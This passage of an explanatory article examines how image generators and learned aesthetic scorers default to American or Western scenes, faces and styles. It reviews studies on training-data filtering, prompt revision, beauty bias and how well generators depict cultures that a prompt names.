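# Western-centric aesthetics in image generators and learned aesthetic scorers

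## What are image generators, aesthetic scorers and defaults?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written request called a prompt. An aesthetic scorer is a model that predicts how much people would like the look of an image, and it usually learns this from people's ratings of other images. Developers use these scorers to select the pictures that generators learn from and to tune what the generators produce. Researchers have found that generators often lean towards American and European scenes when the prompt names no place, and that the ratings behind some widely used scorers come from rather narrow groups of people.

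A generator's default is whatever it draws for the features that a prompt leaves open. If a user types only "a wedding", a picture of the bride still has to show her in particular clothes, such as a white dress or a red sari, and in a particular place, such as a church, a courtyard or a registry office. It also has to show light from some direction at some time of day. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) gave the prompt "people getting married" to Flux-1, an older generator, and the images tended to show Western settings and white couples.

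In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) ran 280 everyday prompts of this kind, such as "a living room", through three commercial systems. For "a couple", Google's Imagen 4 used a language model to rewrite the prompt before the image model drew anything. The new prompt described a man in a light blue linen shirt and khaki shorts and a woman in a white sundress, embracing on a beach in the golden light of sunset.

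### From web images to a finished picture

Most of the work behind a generated picture happens before anyone types a prompt. Microsoft's engineers have published a detailed, start-to-finish account of how they built one current generator, *Mage-Flow* (2026). They began with roughly 10 billion images with accompanying text, collected from large open datasets. Automatic filters discarded broken files, blurred or overexposed pictures, watermarked images, pornography, pages full of text, and anything with a low aesthetic score. After near-duplicates were removed, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) wrote new captions for the remaining images, ranging from bare phrases to descriptions of lighting, viewpoint and atmosphere. This left about 1.3 billion image-text pairs.

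Keeping only the images whose predicted score exceeds a threshold goes by the name of aesthetic filtering, and it is the earliest point at which a scorer can act. Microsoft's team raised the threshold at every stage of training:

| Stage of training | Pairs of image and text | Lowest aesthetic score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 256 pixels | 1.2 billion | 4.5 |
| Pre-training, 512 pixels | 600 million | 5.5 |
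| Pre-training, 1024 pixels | 300 million | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 150 million | 6.5 |

The limits on resolution and watermarks tightened along with the aesthetic limit, so the aesthetic limit alone does not explain the shrinking totals. Still, the last images the model trained on all had high predicted aesthetic scores.

Other developers work in much the same order. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Alibaba's generator Qwen-Image had its training images filtered first for resolution and broken files, then for the match between image and text and for aesthetic score. The recipe in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) drops every image that scores below 60 on the scorer ArtiMuse. For *WeLM-Image* (2026), engineers at Tencent cut about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion. They built their own scorer from judgments, by people or by other models, about which of two images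 looks better. They describe its output as a flexible signal for mixing training data, with no single cut-off.

The best-known open scorer is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor (LAP), which the non-profit LAION released in 2022. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on images selected with LAP, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026). LAP is still in use, for example as an optional filter in *BlendFusion* (2026), a method for producing synthetic training images.

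LAP does not work from an image's pixels. Its input is a CLIP embedding. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a long list of numbers, the embedding. Training pushes the list for an image and the list for its own caption close together, and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists $a$ and $b$:

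$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its caption is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Developers use it to discard images whose captions do not fit. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) explains that many generators also pass the user's prompt through CLIP's text network or a text encoder called T5. If an image's embedding does not capture a difference, such as one between two regional styles of wedding dress, a scorer with no other input cannot detect it.

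The generator itself learns by repairing damaged pictures. In diffusion, training mixes each image with random noise and teaches a network to undo the damage. Tencent and Microsoft both use a close relative called flow matching, whose formula is short. Let $z$ be a training image in compressed form, $\varepsilon$ a sample of random noise, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,\varepsilon,\qquad v^{*}=\varepsilon-z$$

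At $t=0$ the mixture $z_t$ is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict $v^{*}$, the direction from the image towards the noise, by minimising the squared error. To generate a new image, the system starts from pure noise and moves in small steps opposite the predicted direction. The base version of *WeLM-Image* uses 50 steps.

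This arithmetic alone can produce a default. The prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all the training images that fit the mixture and the caption. When the mixture is nearly all noise, only the caption limits which images those are. If nine in ten training pictures with captions like "a wedding" show a white dress, a perfectly trained generator would draw a white dress about nine times in ten for such a caption. Real generators often exaggerate these imbalances. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training set.

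Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Researchers have used it to steer generators towards depicting a wider mix of people. A scorer can influence fine-tuning by selecting the examples, as in the last row of the table above.

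A scorer can also supply the training signal. The generator produces several images for one prompt, a reward model grades them, and training makes the higher-graded ones more likely. Tencent's engineers built one reward model for aesthetics alone, using comparisons between two images for the same prompt. Microsoft's team used about 20,000 prompts, about 4,000 of them for aesthetics. For those, a general vision-language model graded the images under written instructions about lighting, composition, colour harmony, texture and artistic style. The aesthetic preferences in Microsoft's method therefore come from whoever wrote the instructions and from the vision-language model's training data, rather than from a rater pool in the usual sense (the people whose ratings a scorer learns from).

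When a user submits a request, many commercial products have a language model rewrite it before the image model receives it, a step called prompt revision. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style". Programmers can read such revisions through the companies' programming interfaces, but people who use the ordinary websites cannot, and Urman and colleagues note that users typically cannot switch the step off. There is no image to score during prompt revision, but a developer could train the rewriting model on the scores of the images its prompts produce. Researchers also use LAP to grade the images that generators produce, and a product can use a scorer to choose which of several candidates to show.

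### Four meanings of "Western-centric"

People who call generated images Western-centric may have different faults in mind. Often they mean the objects and settings that appear by default. Participants in the study *Back to the Communities* (2025) noted that "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Most found this a problem. Some granted that an ambiguous request needs some default, but did not accept that it should always be Western.

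Another question is whether the faces and bodies that a generator draws as attractive follow Western ideals. This needs its own evidence because a model can draw mostly white people whether or not the prompt is flattering. Porikli and Porikli prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for people with flattering descriptions, such as attractive, smart, successful and fit, and for people with unflattering ones. White people made up 79% of the flattering set and 81% of the unflattering set, so the model defaulted heavily to white people but, on this test, showed no link between whiteness and flattering descriptions. The test is blunt because it pools beauty with intelligence and success, and race is only one part of any beauty ideal.

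Style is also separate from the people and setting an image shows. A generator could dress the bride in a sari, seat her in a courtyard in Jaipur, and still render the scene with the blurred background and amber light of an American wedding magazine. The audit of LAP by Taylor and colleagues shows that scores can follow different patterns for the people in a picture and for its artistic tradition. Among web images, those with captions mentioning Asian or African communities were more likely to reach a score of 6.5 than those with captions mentioning Europeans, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white. Yet none of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania at New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art reached 6.

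Critics also complain that generators depict other cultures badly when the prompt does name them. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists swimwear, an excess of Brazilian flags and favela backgrounds as the most exaggerated details for a celebration in Brazil, and oversized flags, township scenes and Zulu beadwork for a meal in South Africa. This reduction of a culture to a few signs, whatever the subject, is called flattening. Smith and colleagues distinguish stereotyping from what they call fidelity bias, where the picture is wrong more often for some groups than for others, and a generator can have either fault without the other. None of the Brazilian details would count as a Western default. A developer who adds local markers to avoid Western defaults such as bacon and eggs can easily end up with more stereotyped details, such as flags.

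### What "Western" covers

"Western" loosely refers to Europe, North America and the societies that Europeans settled, such as Australia. Psychologists use a more specific label, WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) criticised behavioural scientists for making broad claims about human psychology from samples drawn entirely from such societies. The documentation for one of the datasets behind LAP also uses the label, describing its raters as "largely WEIRD", but acknowledges that the dataset's makers did not survey who the raters were.

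WEIRD combines five properties that often don't occur together, and it divides societies into two groups. Some researchers prefer a graded measure, which compares countries by their people's answers to the World Values Survey. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* uses it to measure each country's distance from the United States. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* uses the same distance, which is 0 for the United States and at most 1, as a continuous indicator of how WEIRD a country is. This is an improvement, but the survey covers values, beliefs and practices, so two countries with similar scores could still furnish their living rooms quite differently.

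"Western" may be too broad a description of the default in image generators. Urman and colleagues compared revisions of prompts that named a country with revisions of the same prompts without one, using 1 minus the cosine between their embeddings. A low value means that the country is close to what the system writes by default. The United States had the lowest values, 0.21 to 0.31 across the three systems, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. Part of that gap may be an effect of language, because the Finnish prompts were in Finnish and the American ones in English. But Swiss and Nordic contexts were also the most flattened of the 31 studied. Whatever the topic, the systems added at least one of each context's ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", to between 77% and 96% of prompts, which is harder to attribute to language. This evidence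 suggests that the default is American, or at most Anglo-American, and that Finland is outside it.

Japan fits neither label well. It is educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and *Culture and Attention* (Masuda, Batdorj and Senzaki, 2020) lists it among the G7 countries, outside which psychologists have done comparatively little cross-cultural research. It is not Western in the usual sense, but 60 of the 177 museum images that LAP scored at 6.5 or more were Japanese woodblock prints. Taylor and colleagues connect this with a long Western fascination with "eastern" art. On that reading, a high score for Hokusai is a sign of Western taste, so Japanese examples cannot easily refute the claim of Western bias. LAP generally gives higher scores to flat, realistic landscapes, which would explain the same scores more simply.

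Results vary within Eastern Europe. Romania had one of the three lowest average flattening scores, alongside the United States and Germany, but one of OpenAI's systems responded to "A party in Ukraine" with traditional embroidered shirts and yellow-blue ribbons. Latin America is also hard to classify. Mexico has a fair claim to count as Western because it lies in North America and its main language and majority religion came from Europe. However, the words that set Mexico apart in the revised prompts include "sombrero", "mariachi", "cactus" and "tacos", which is evidence against grouping it with the West.

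## What does a generator draw when the prompt names no culture?

The first measurements date from 2022, when Stable Diffusion was new. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images each of household objects such as front doors and armchairs, using plain prompts of the form "a photo of a kitchen". They then did the same with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa" added to the prompts. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the images for each continent and checked which average was closest to each plain image. The North American average was closest for 96% of kitchens, 99% of front doors, 99% of armchairs and every backyard.

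Those numbers are less decisive than they look because the test offered few alternatives. It had no European average to compare against, so it can't distinguish an American kitchen from a Danish one. It also compares the model's images only with each other. The images for "in Africa" mostly showed poverty, and a plain picture of any well-kept kitchen would be far from that stereotype, wherever the kitchen was.

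Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, recruited 540 participants in 27 countries and showed each of them 80 images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The images covered ten common nouns, including house, city, wedding, kitchen and flag. Half came from prompts that named the participant's country and half from prompts that named no country. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each image reflected their own surroundings. The average rating was 2.39 without the country's name and 3.49 with it.

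| Country | Score, no country named | Score, country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |

When the prompt named no country, the scores didn't separate Western countries from the others. Germans recognised their surroundings less than South Africans did, and Greece scored lowest of the 27 countries. The scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) and had no relation to its GDP per head (−0.03). The oddest result is India's, which came second overall and first for DALL-E 2 alone.

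Raters in some countries may give higher marks than raters in others. The last column partly avoids this problem because the same people marked both sets of images. The gain is by far the smallest for the United States, where adding "in the United States" changed very little, presumably because the models were already drawing American things. A small gain can also mean that a model draws the named country badly, which may be what happened with South Africa. Fifteen of the 27 countries in the sample were European, South Africa was the only African one, and China was missing.

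### Newer systems

Five more recent open models show much the same default. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1, NextStep-1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image on 36 kinds of subject, from staple foods to brides. Each subject was prompted with no country named, and also as it would appear in China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers grouped each model's images into clusters by their CLIP embeddings and compared how each country's images were distributed across the clusters. Images with no country named were most similar to the American ones, with a proximity of 0.892. The next closest pair was China and South Korea, at 0.888, so the models distinguished American images from those with no country named about as poorly as they distinguished Chinese images from South Korean ones.

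The default was also modern. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals looked traditional for most of the countries, but often looked modern for the United States and for prompts with no country. Images for India were again often similar to the American and unmarked ones. The United States was the only Western country in the test, so the result can't show whether French or Australian images would have been just as similar to the unmarked ones.

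Geographic tests of this kind are hard to find for GPT Image 2, Google's latest image models, FLUX.2 or ByteDance's Seedream. Urman and colleagues found that rewritten prompts are closest to American ones, but this finding concerns text rather than pictures. It is therefore unclear whether the newest systems still draw an American kitchen by default, although nothing suggests that the default has moved elsewhere.

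There is better evidence on how narrow the defaults of current systems are. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, gave FLUX.2, Qwen-Image, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 140 prompts such as "a successful person", and generated 50 images per prompt from each model. They sorted the results into recurring scenes and calculated an effective number of scenes, where $\pi_c$ is the share of images that show scene $c$:

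$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_c \pi_c^2}$$

Fifty images spread evenly over five scenes give 5. If 40 show one scene and the other ten each show a different scene, the result is about 1.6, even though eleven scenes appear.

The positive prompts averaged 3.5 kinds of situation. For "a successful person", 63% of the images showed a man in a suit at an office desk. When people in several countries listed situations in which such values mattered to them, the effective number was 15.2, and they connected success with sport and exams as well as careers. The gap is large, though somewhat inflated because the comparison sets many individuals' answers against the output of one model at a time. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the oldest of the four models, had the widest range of scenes, so newer models are not automatically more varied. These figures don't measure nationality, since an office in Seoul and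 one in Chicago would count as the same situation.

### Default people

Bianchi and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for "the face of an attractive person" and got faces close to what they call a white ideal, with pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair. They judged this by eye from 100 images.

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*. They compiled a taxonomy of words for skin, hair, facial features and general appearance, and used it to build 1,496 prompts, balanced between men, women and non-binary people and between flattering, unflattering and neutral adjectives. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model from the stock-image company Freepik, each generated one image from the original prompt and another from a description that a language model had expanded it into, for a total of 5,984 images. Sixty social media users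 living in the UK rated 1,200 of them, with three raters per image.

The annotators placed 86.5% of the images in the lighter half of the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale of six skin types, and 45% in the lightest type. They judged about 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34. Their agreement on skin tone was good (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The figure of 86.5% may overstate the preference for white people, because some prompts asked for blue or green eyes, which pushes towards light skin, and many East Asian people would also fall in the lighter half of the scale. Flattery did not explain the result, since neutral prompts for women produced the lightest skin of all, lighter than flattering prompts for men or for non-binary people. This agrees with Porikli and Porikli's finding that the preference for white people appears with or without praise.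 Individual cases in which the default overrode the request are perhaps more telling. Some of the men "with deep wrinkles" had no visible wrinkles, and the women "with narrow lips" had full ones. However, the ratings as a whole did not show that the models consistently resist unflattering features.

The language of the prompt may also matter. The news site Infobae reported on a study from Spain's Universidad Europea of 359 portraits of women by Copilot, Leonardo, Firefly and Midjourney. Most of the women were white, young and thin. Firefly drew some Black and Latina women for English prompts but reverted to a single type for Spanish prompts, even though many Latin Americans speak Spanish.

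*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, October 2026) is the widest audit of attractiveness. It collected 51,300 faces from 27 generators, including current systems such as GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Midjourney v8, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. The prompts asked for subjects such as a Nigerian female pharmacist facing the camera, and never mentioned looks. Three models trained on people's judgments of real faces scored the generated faces and 89,435 photographs. A panel of 550 American adults also rated a sample. For all 23 generators with enough images to compare, the panel rated the generated faces as more attractive than the photographs.

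White faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian ones for every generator on both main automatic measures. One of them, SCUT, was trained on Chinese raters' judgments of only Asian and white faces, so its scores for Black faces might well be inaccurate. Alvero and colleagues therefore ran the same measures on the photographs. On SCUT's five-point scale, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 points in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. The generators therefore seem to widen the gap, though this check can't rule out that SCUT responds differently to the same polish on white and Black faces.

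Newer releases have not closed the gap. On SCUT, it grew from 0.50 points in FLUX.1 dev to 1.09 in FLUX.2, and from 0.49 in GPT Image 1.5 to 0.67 in GPT Image 2. Midjourney's gap narrowed and then widened again.

The three measures agreed only about the bottom of the ranking, where they placed Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces. SCUT put white faces at the top, while the other main measure, trained on a multi-ethnic set of faces, put Korean faces there. This pattern looks more like a penalty on darker skin than a preference for Europeans, so "Western beauty ideal" is not quite the right name for it. These comparisons used prompts that named a race or nationality, so they show how generators treat each group, not whom they draw when the prompt names none.

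### Default picture styles

Evidence on style comes almost entirely from older systems. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied what Midjourney draws when it can't interpret a prompt. They prompted version 6.1 with 130 invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, abbreviations and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts produced the same few pictures. One, a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat, appeared so often that the researchers named it "Lady-Birdhead".

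They then searched 757,728 images that users had made with short prompts in versions 1 to 6.1 for clusters of nearly alike pictures whose prompts had nothing in common. They found 4,715, containing just under 5% of the images. Portraits, dreamlike scenes and elaborate cityscapes reappeared, but the ten motifs from the first experiment did not reappear exactly, because that experiment had fixed the random starting noise.

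Simonen and colleagues see similarities to European painting in these fallback pictures: Caspar David Friedrich's solitary figures before a landscape, Bosch and Bruegel, and the feathered hats of portraits from Titian to Klimt. This reading is plausible, but they did not compare the pictures systematically with any other tradition. Western users can encounter the same failure, since the test words included the Finnish word for horse as well as the Tagalog word for forest. This suggests that a language's scarcity in the training data matters more than the continent it comes from.

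A date in the prompt can also affect the style of the image. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) had three models draw 100 timeless activities, such as listening to music, in ten periods. A classifier labelled each of the 30,000 images as a drawing, engraving, illustration, painting, colour photograph or monochrome picture. It labelled 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's 17th-century scenes as engravings, but 86% of Stable Diffusion 3's and 88% of FLUX.1 schnell's as paintings. For the 1910s, between 73% and 82% of the images were monochrome, depending on the model.

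Requesting photorealism and discouraging monochrome changed the images less than one would expect. Even with these prompts, 83% of Stable Diffusion XL's 17th-century scenes looked like engravings. Scenes from the 1930s shifted from monochrome to painting rather than to colour photography. The models evidently depict a period in the medium used to record it. The results don't show whether the models favour European depictions, because a classifier with a single "painting" category can't distinguish a Dutch interior from a Mughal miniature.

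### Choosing a yardstick

A generator's default can be skewed by one standard and not by another. Researchers have used at least three standards: the images on the web, the world's population and the surroundings of the person writing the prompt.

In *Where Do Images Come From*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the places mentioned in English captions from three large training datasets. The captions covered houses and 19 other everyday things. Of those that mentioned a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. If a generator drew houses in these proportions, the prompt "a house" would produce an American, British or Canadian one about half the time.

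| Yardstick | US, British and Canadian share it calls for | Verdict on a share of 48% |
|---|---|---|
| English captions on the web | 48% | No skew |
| World population | 5–6% | About eight times too high |
| Surroundings of a user in Lagos | Almost none | Far too high |
| Surroundings of a user in Chicago | Nearly all | Too low |

The web is the right comparison for testing whether a model has exaggerated its training data, but using it means accepting any skew in the data as correct. Each region's share of the captions also varies with their language. In the Spanish captions of one of the same datasets, South America's share was 26.4%. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares of the captions, with a correlation of 0.82 across the three datasets.

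A single picture can't represent cultures in proportion to their population, though that standard sounds fairer. Over many pictures, a generator that matched the world's population would draw a Greek house about once in 800 attempts, and Greek participants would probably rate it as low as they rated DALL-E 2. Some participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested showing several results from different cultural settings, which would at least make proportions possible. Matching the user's surroundings, the standard used in the 2023 survey, avoids the problem only if the system knows where the user is.

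Researchers don't always keep to one standard. Bianchi and colleagues judge front doors against the whole world, objecting that the generated ones are American when most doors are elsewhere, but they judge occupations against American labour statistics. An automatic classifier labelled 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States are white. The gap would have been wider if they had compared the images with programmers worldwide, many of whom live in India and China.

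## How well do generators depict cultures that the prompt names?

Naming a country in the prompt improved the pictures in Basu and colleagues' survey, but they still did not closely match people's surroundings. Later studies have asked local people what is still wrong with such pictures.

Sometimes generators leave out what the prompt names or draw the wrong thing. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "an image of banku", a Ghanaian dumpling, produced a picture of a bank. For a Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, a model drew mountains and fjords but no costume. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants from the Indian state of Karnataka reported that the prompt "Onam", a festival, produced images of people mourning a death.

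Other images show the requested subject in a stereotyped scene. *Back to the Communities* reports that Google's Gemini, when asked for a birthday party in Ireland, produced parties with leprechaun hats, shamrocks and Irish flags. *Exposing Blindspots* gives safari scenes for Nigeria as another example.

A picture can also leave out something that members of the culture take for granted. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, give the example of a prompt for a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, where models often draw the couple but omit the sacred fire or the priest. The prompt mentions neither, so a test that only checks the picture against the prompt's wording would miss the omission.

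These studies all used raters from the countries depicted, as did Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*. Their designs differ a good deal:

| Study | Countries | What raters judged | Models rated | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | 10 | 3,637 images of social scenes | GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 dev | 3 per image, at least 25 per country |
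| Rege and colleagues | 64 | 300 named artifacts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 dev | 3 per artifact and model |
| Bayramli and colleagues | 10 | 150 landmarks, garments and dishes per country | Stable Diffusion XL and 3 Medium, FLUX.1 dev | 3 per country |
| *Exposing Blindspots* | 6 | Generated images and edited versions of them | Five open model families | 17 in total |
| *Back to the Communities* | 8 | 312 images on everyday themes | Gemini | About 3 per country |

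### What the prompt states and what it implies

Nayak and colleagues started with statements about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that draws on interviews with communities. A language model turned these statements into prompts such as "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". Local people then voted on which prompts to keep, which left 983. Raters had to be nationals of the country who were born and spent most of their childhood there. They scored each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt. When they gave less than 1, they marked whether the image failed to match something the prompt stated, something it implied, or both.

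Images fell short of a full score in 44% of ratings. Raters found fault with stated elements in 68% of those ratings (about 30% of all ratings) and with implied elements in 49% (about 22% of all ratings), with some overlap. It is rather surprising that stated elements did worse, since the prompt had asked for them outright.

GPT-Image had the best average match with the prompt (0.85), followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and FLUX.1 dev (0.63). GPT-Image's errors were split about evenly between stated and implied elements, while most errors by the two open models concerned stated ones. The comparison covers only prompts for which all four models produced images. Imagen 3's safety filter blocked 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because they involved children, so many family scenes were probably excluded.

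Raters flagged between 10% and 16% of each model's images as stereotyped. Those flags correlated only weakly with the overall score (−0.21), while the match with the prompt correlated strongly with it (0.68). A developer who used only the overall scores could easily miss a model's stereotypes.

### How much a name tells the model

Rege and colleagues collected their 300 artifacts from Wikimedia. They fall into 32 subcategories, such as dumplings, hats and fortifications, under the broader headings of food, fashion, architecture, art, celebrations and people. The method measures how much the images change when the prompt explains what the artifact is. For banku, it works as follows:

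1. Generate images from the name alone: "An image of banku".
2. Generate images from a fuller prompt: "An image of banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana".
3. Generate 80 images from the category alone: "An image of a dumpling".
4. Turn all the images into embeddings, and measure how similar the images from steps 1 and 2 are to the generic dumplings.
5. Subtract the similarity for the name alone from the similarity for the fuller prompt.

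If $n$ is the name, $c$ the category, $r$ the country and $I(\cdot)$ the images that a prompt produces, the score is

$$s(a)=\mathrm{sim}\big(I(a),\,I(c)\big),\qquad \Delta=0.5+s(n,c,r)-s(n)$$

The 0.5 only shifts the scale. Images of pierogi generated from the name alone had a similarity of 0.83 to generic dumplings, and images of banku had 0.49. If the fuller prompt raised both to 0.85, the gain would be 0.02 for pierogi and 0.36 for banku. A large gain means the name alone gave the model little information.

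The score measures a shift towards the generic category, which isn't necessarily an improvement. The fuller prompt produced something closer to banku, and the score would increase greatly, even though the result looked like a generic dumpling to a Ghanaian viewer.

The gain correlated modestly with raters' judgments of how closely an image resembled real photographs. The correlation was between −0.30 and −0.38 for FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, depending on the model and the type of embedding, and close to zero for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The correlations for the first two are negative because a large gain indicates a poor resemblance. Automatic comparison with real photographs correlated better with the ratings, at 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models. The new method has the advantage of needing no photographs, which can be hard to find for obscure artifacts.

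### Which countries fare worst

Bayramli and colleagues showed raters each generated image beside three real photographs and asked them to score it from 1 to 5. With FLUX.1 dev, images for the United States and the United Kingdom matched their descriptions best in all three categories (clothing, food and architecture). The lowest averages were 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing, 1.55 for South Korean food and 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture.

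The rest of the ranking follows this pattern less closely. The study classed China as well represented, partly because of its geopolitical power, yet China came last for similarity to real photographs in all three categories with Stable Diffusion XL. Pakistan came first for clothing with the same model, and Spain came last for architecture with FLUX.1 dev. China's position may partly reflect strict raters, since Nayak and colleagues found that raters in Asian countries tended to give lower marks on several criteria, including plain image quality. Comparisons within one country are safer because strict raters would lower its scores in every category. With FLUX.1 dev, South Korea came second for architecture and third for clothing, but ninth of ten for food.

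Rege and colleagues asked raters how likely they would be to find the pictured item in their country. For FLUX.1 dev, North American artifacts averaged 3.29 out of 5, while the other continents averaged between 2.62 and 2.84. Europe (2.77) scored slightly below Africa (2.83) and Asia (2.84), so the West as a whole did not share North America's advantage.

The type of failure also varies by region. In the comments that Nayak and colleagues collected, raters in Asia complained most about stereotypes and misrepresented traditions, while raters in Africa complained most about generic or Westernised scenes. Raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything specific to their country in the pictures. Canadian raters noted the absence of Indigenous people and of a realistic mix of ethnicities. Two-thirds of comments from Japan and Iran concerned errors in what the prompt implied, such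 as absent rituals or the wrong attire, while about two-thirds of those from Germany, Poland, Canada and Brazil concerned errors in what it stated.

### Editing a picture towards a culture

Users can ask a model to correct a poor result. *Exposing Blindspots* tested this by repeating one instruction five times, in the form "change the image to represent" a given subject in a given country. Local experts rated the original image and the versions after one, three and five edits for image quality and cultural representation, and the study averaged the two scores.

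The ratings mostly fell steeply for four of the five model families. Averaged over all five, they dropped by about 55% for Nigeria, 50% for China, 20% for India and 17% for Kenya. But they also dropped by about 54% for the United States, so much of the loss must come from editing itself, which blurs and distorts pictures of any culture. The ratings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stayed almost steady, but that model also changed the pictures least.

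CLIPScore, a standard measure based on CLIP similarity between image and prompt, rose by 0.7% on average over the same edits, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no problem.

In other experiments in the study, the researchers gave the editors a neutral mannequin and instructions to add local writing, food and clothing one at a time. The models often produced gibberish instead of writing. When asked to transform a whole picture into another country's style, the two models tested often changed the colours or added flags but left buildings and clothes much as they were. They tended to turn pictures into drawings or paintings when the target was outside the United States, but kept American versions photographic. The researchers judged these transformations by eye, so the pattern needs to be confirmed with a systematic count.

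### What people in the communities object to

The evaluators in *Back to the Communities* came from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and called about half of those demeaning.

The Swiss evaluators thought every image of their country was stereotyped but none was demeaning. They said the images showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes to tourists. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of the images of their country demeaning. Even prompts for Kampala, the capital, produced rural scenes and poor people, and one evaluator objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". Another feared that such images would put tourists off. Counting only stereotypes would rank Switzerland as the worse case, although only the Ugandans found images of their country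 demeaning.

Evaluators from the same country often disagreed. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one portrait demeaning, but two men did not. In the South Korean group, only the youngest evaluator objected to faces with double eyelids, which she connected with harmful pressure about appearance. Irish evaluators laughed at the repeated pints of Guinness, but those living abroad were more bothered because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced there. Agreement was highest in the Pakistani and Irish groups, each made up of women of similar age, so high agreement may only reflect similarity among the raters.

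Some harms, such as mixing up cultures or failing to depict them recognisably, have little to do with stereotypes. Evaluators from Kazakhstan saw Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian and Russian elements in pictures of their own country, and South Koreans found the mixture of Chinese and Japanese features insensitive. People from minority cultures needed more attempts to get a usable picture, if they got one at all. A Rohingya participant in an earlier workshop had tried almost every available system, and none produced recognisable Rohingya faces or objects.

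The percentages are rough because the study used few evaluators and a single product. Gemini also returned suspiciously similar images for similar prompts, possibly because it reused earlier results, so one stereotyped picture may have been counted several times.

### How far to trust the ratings

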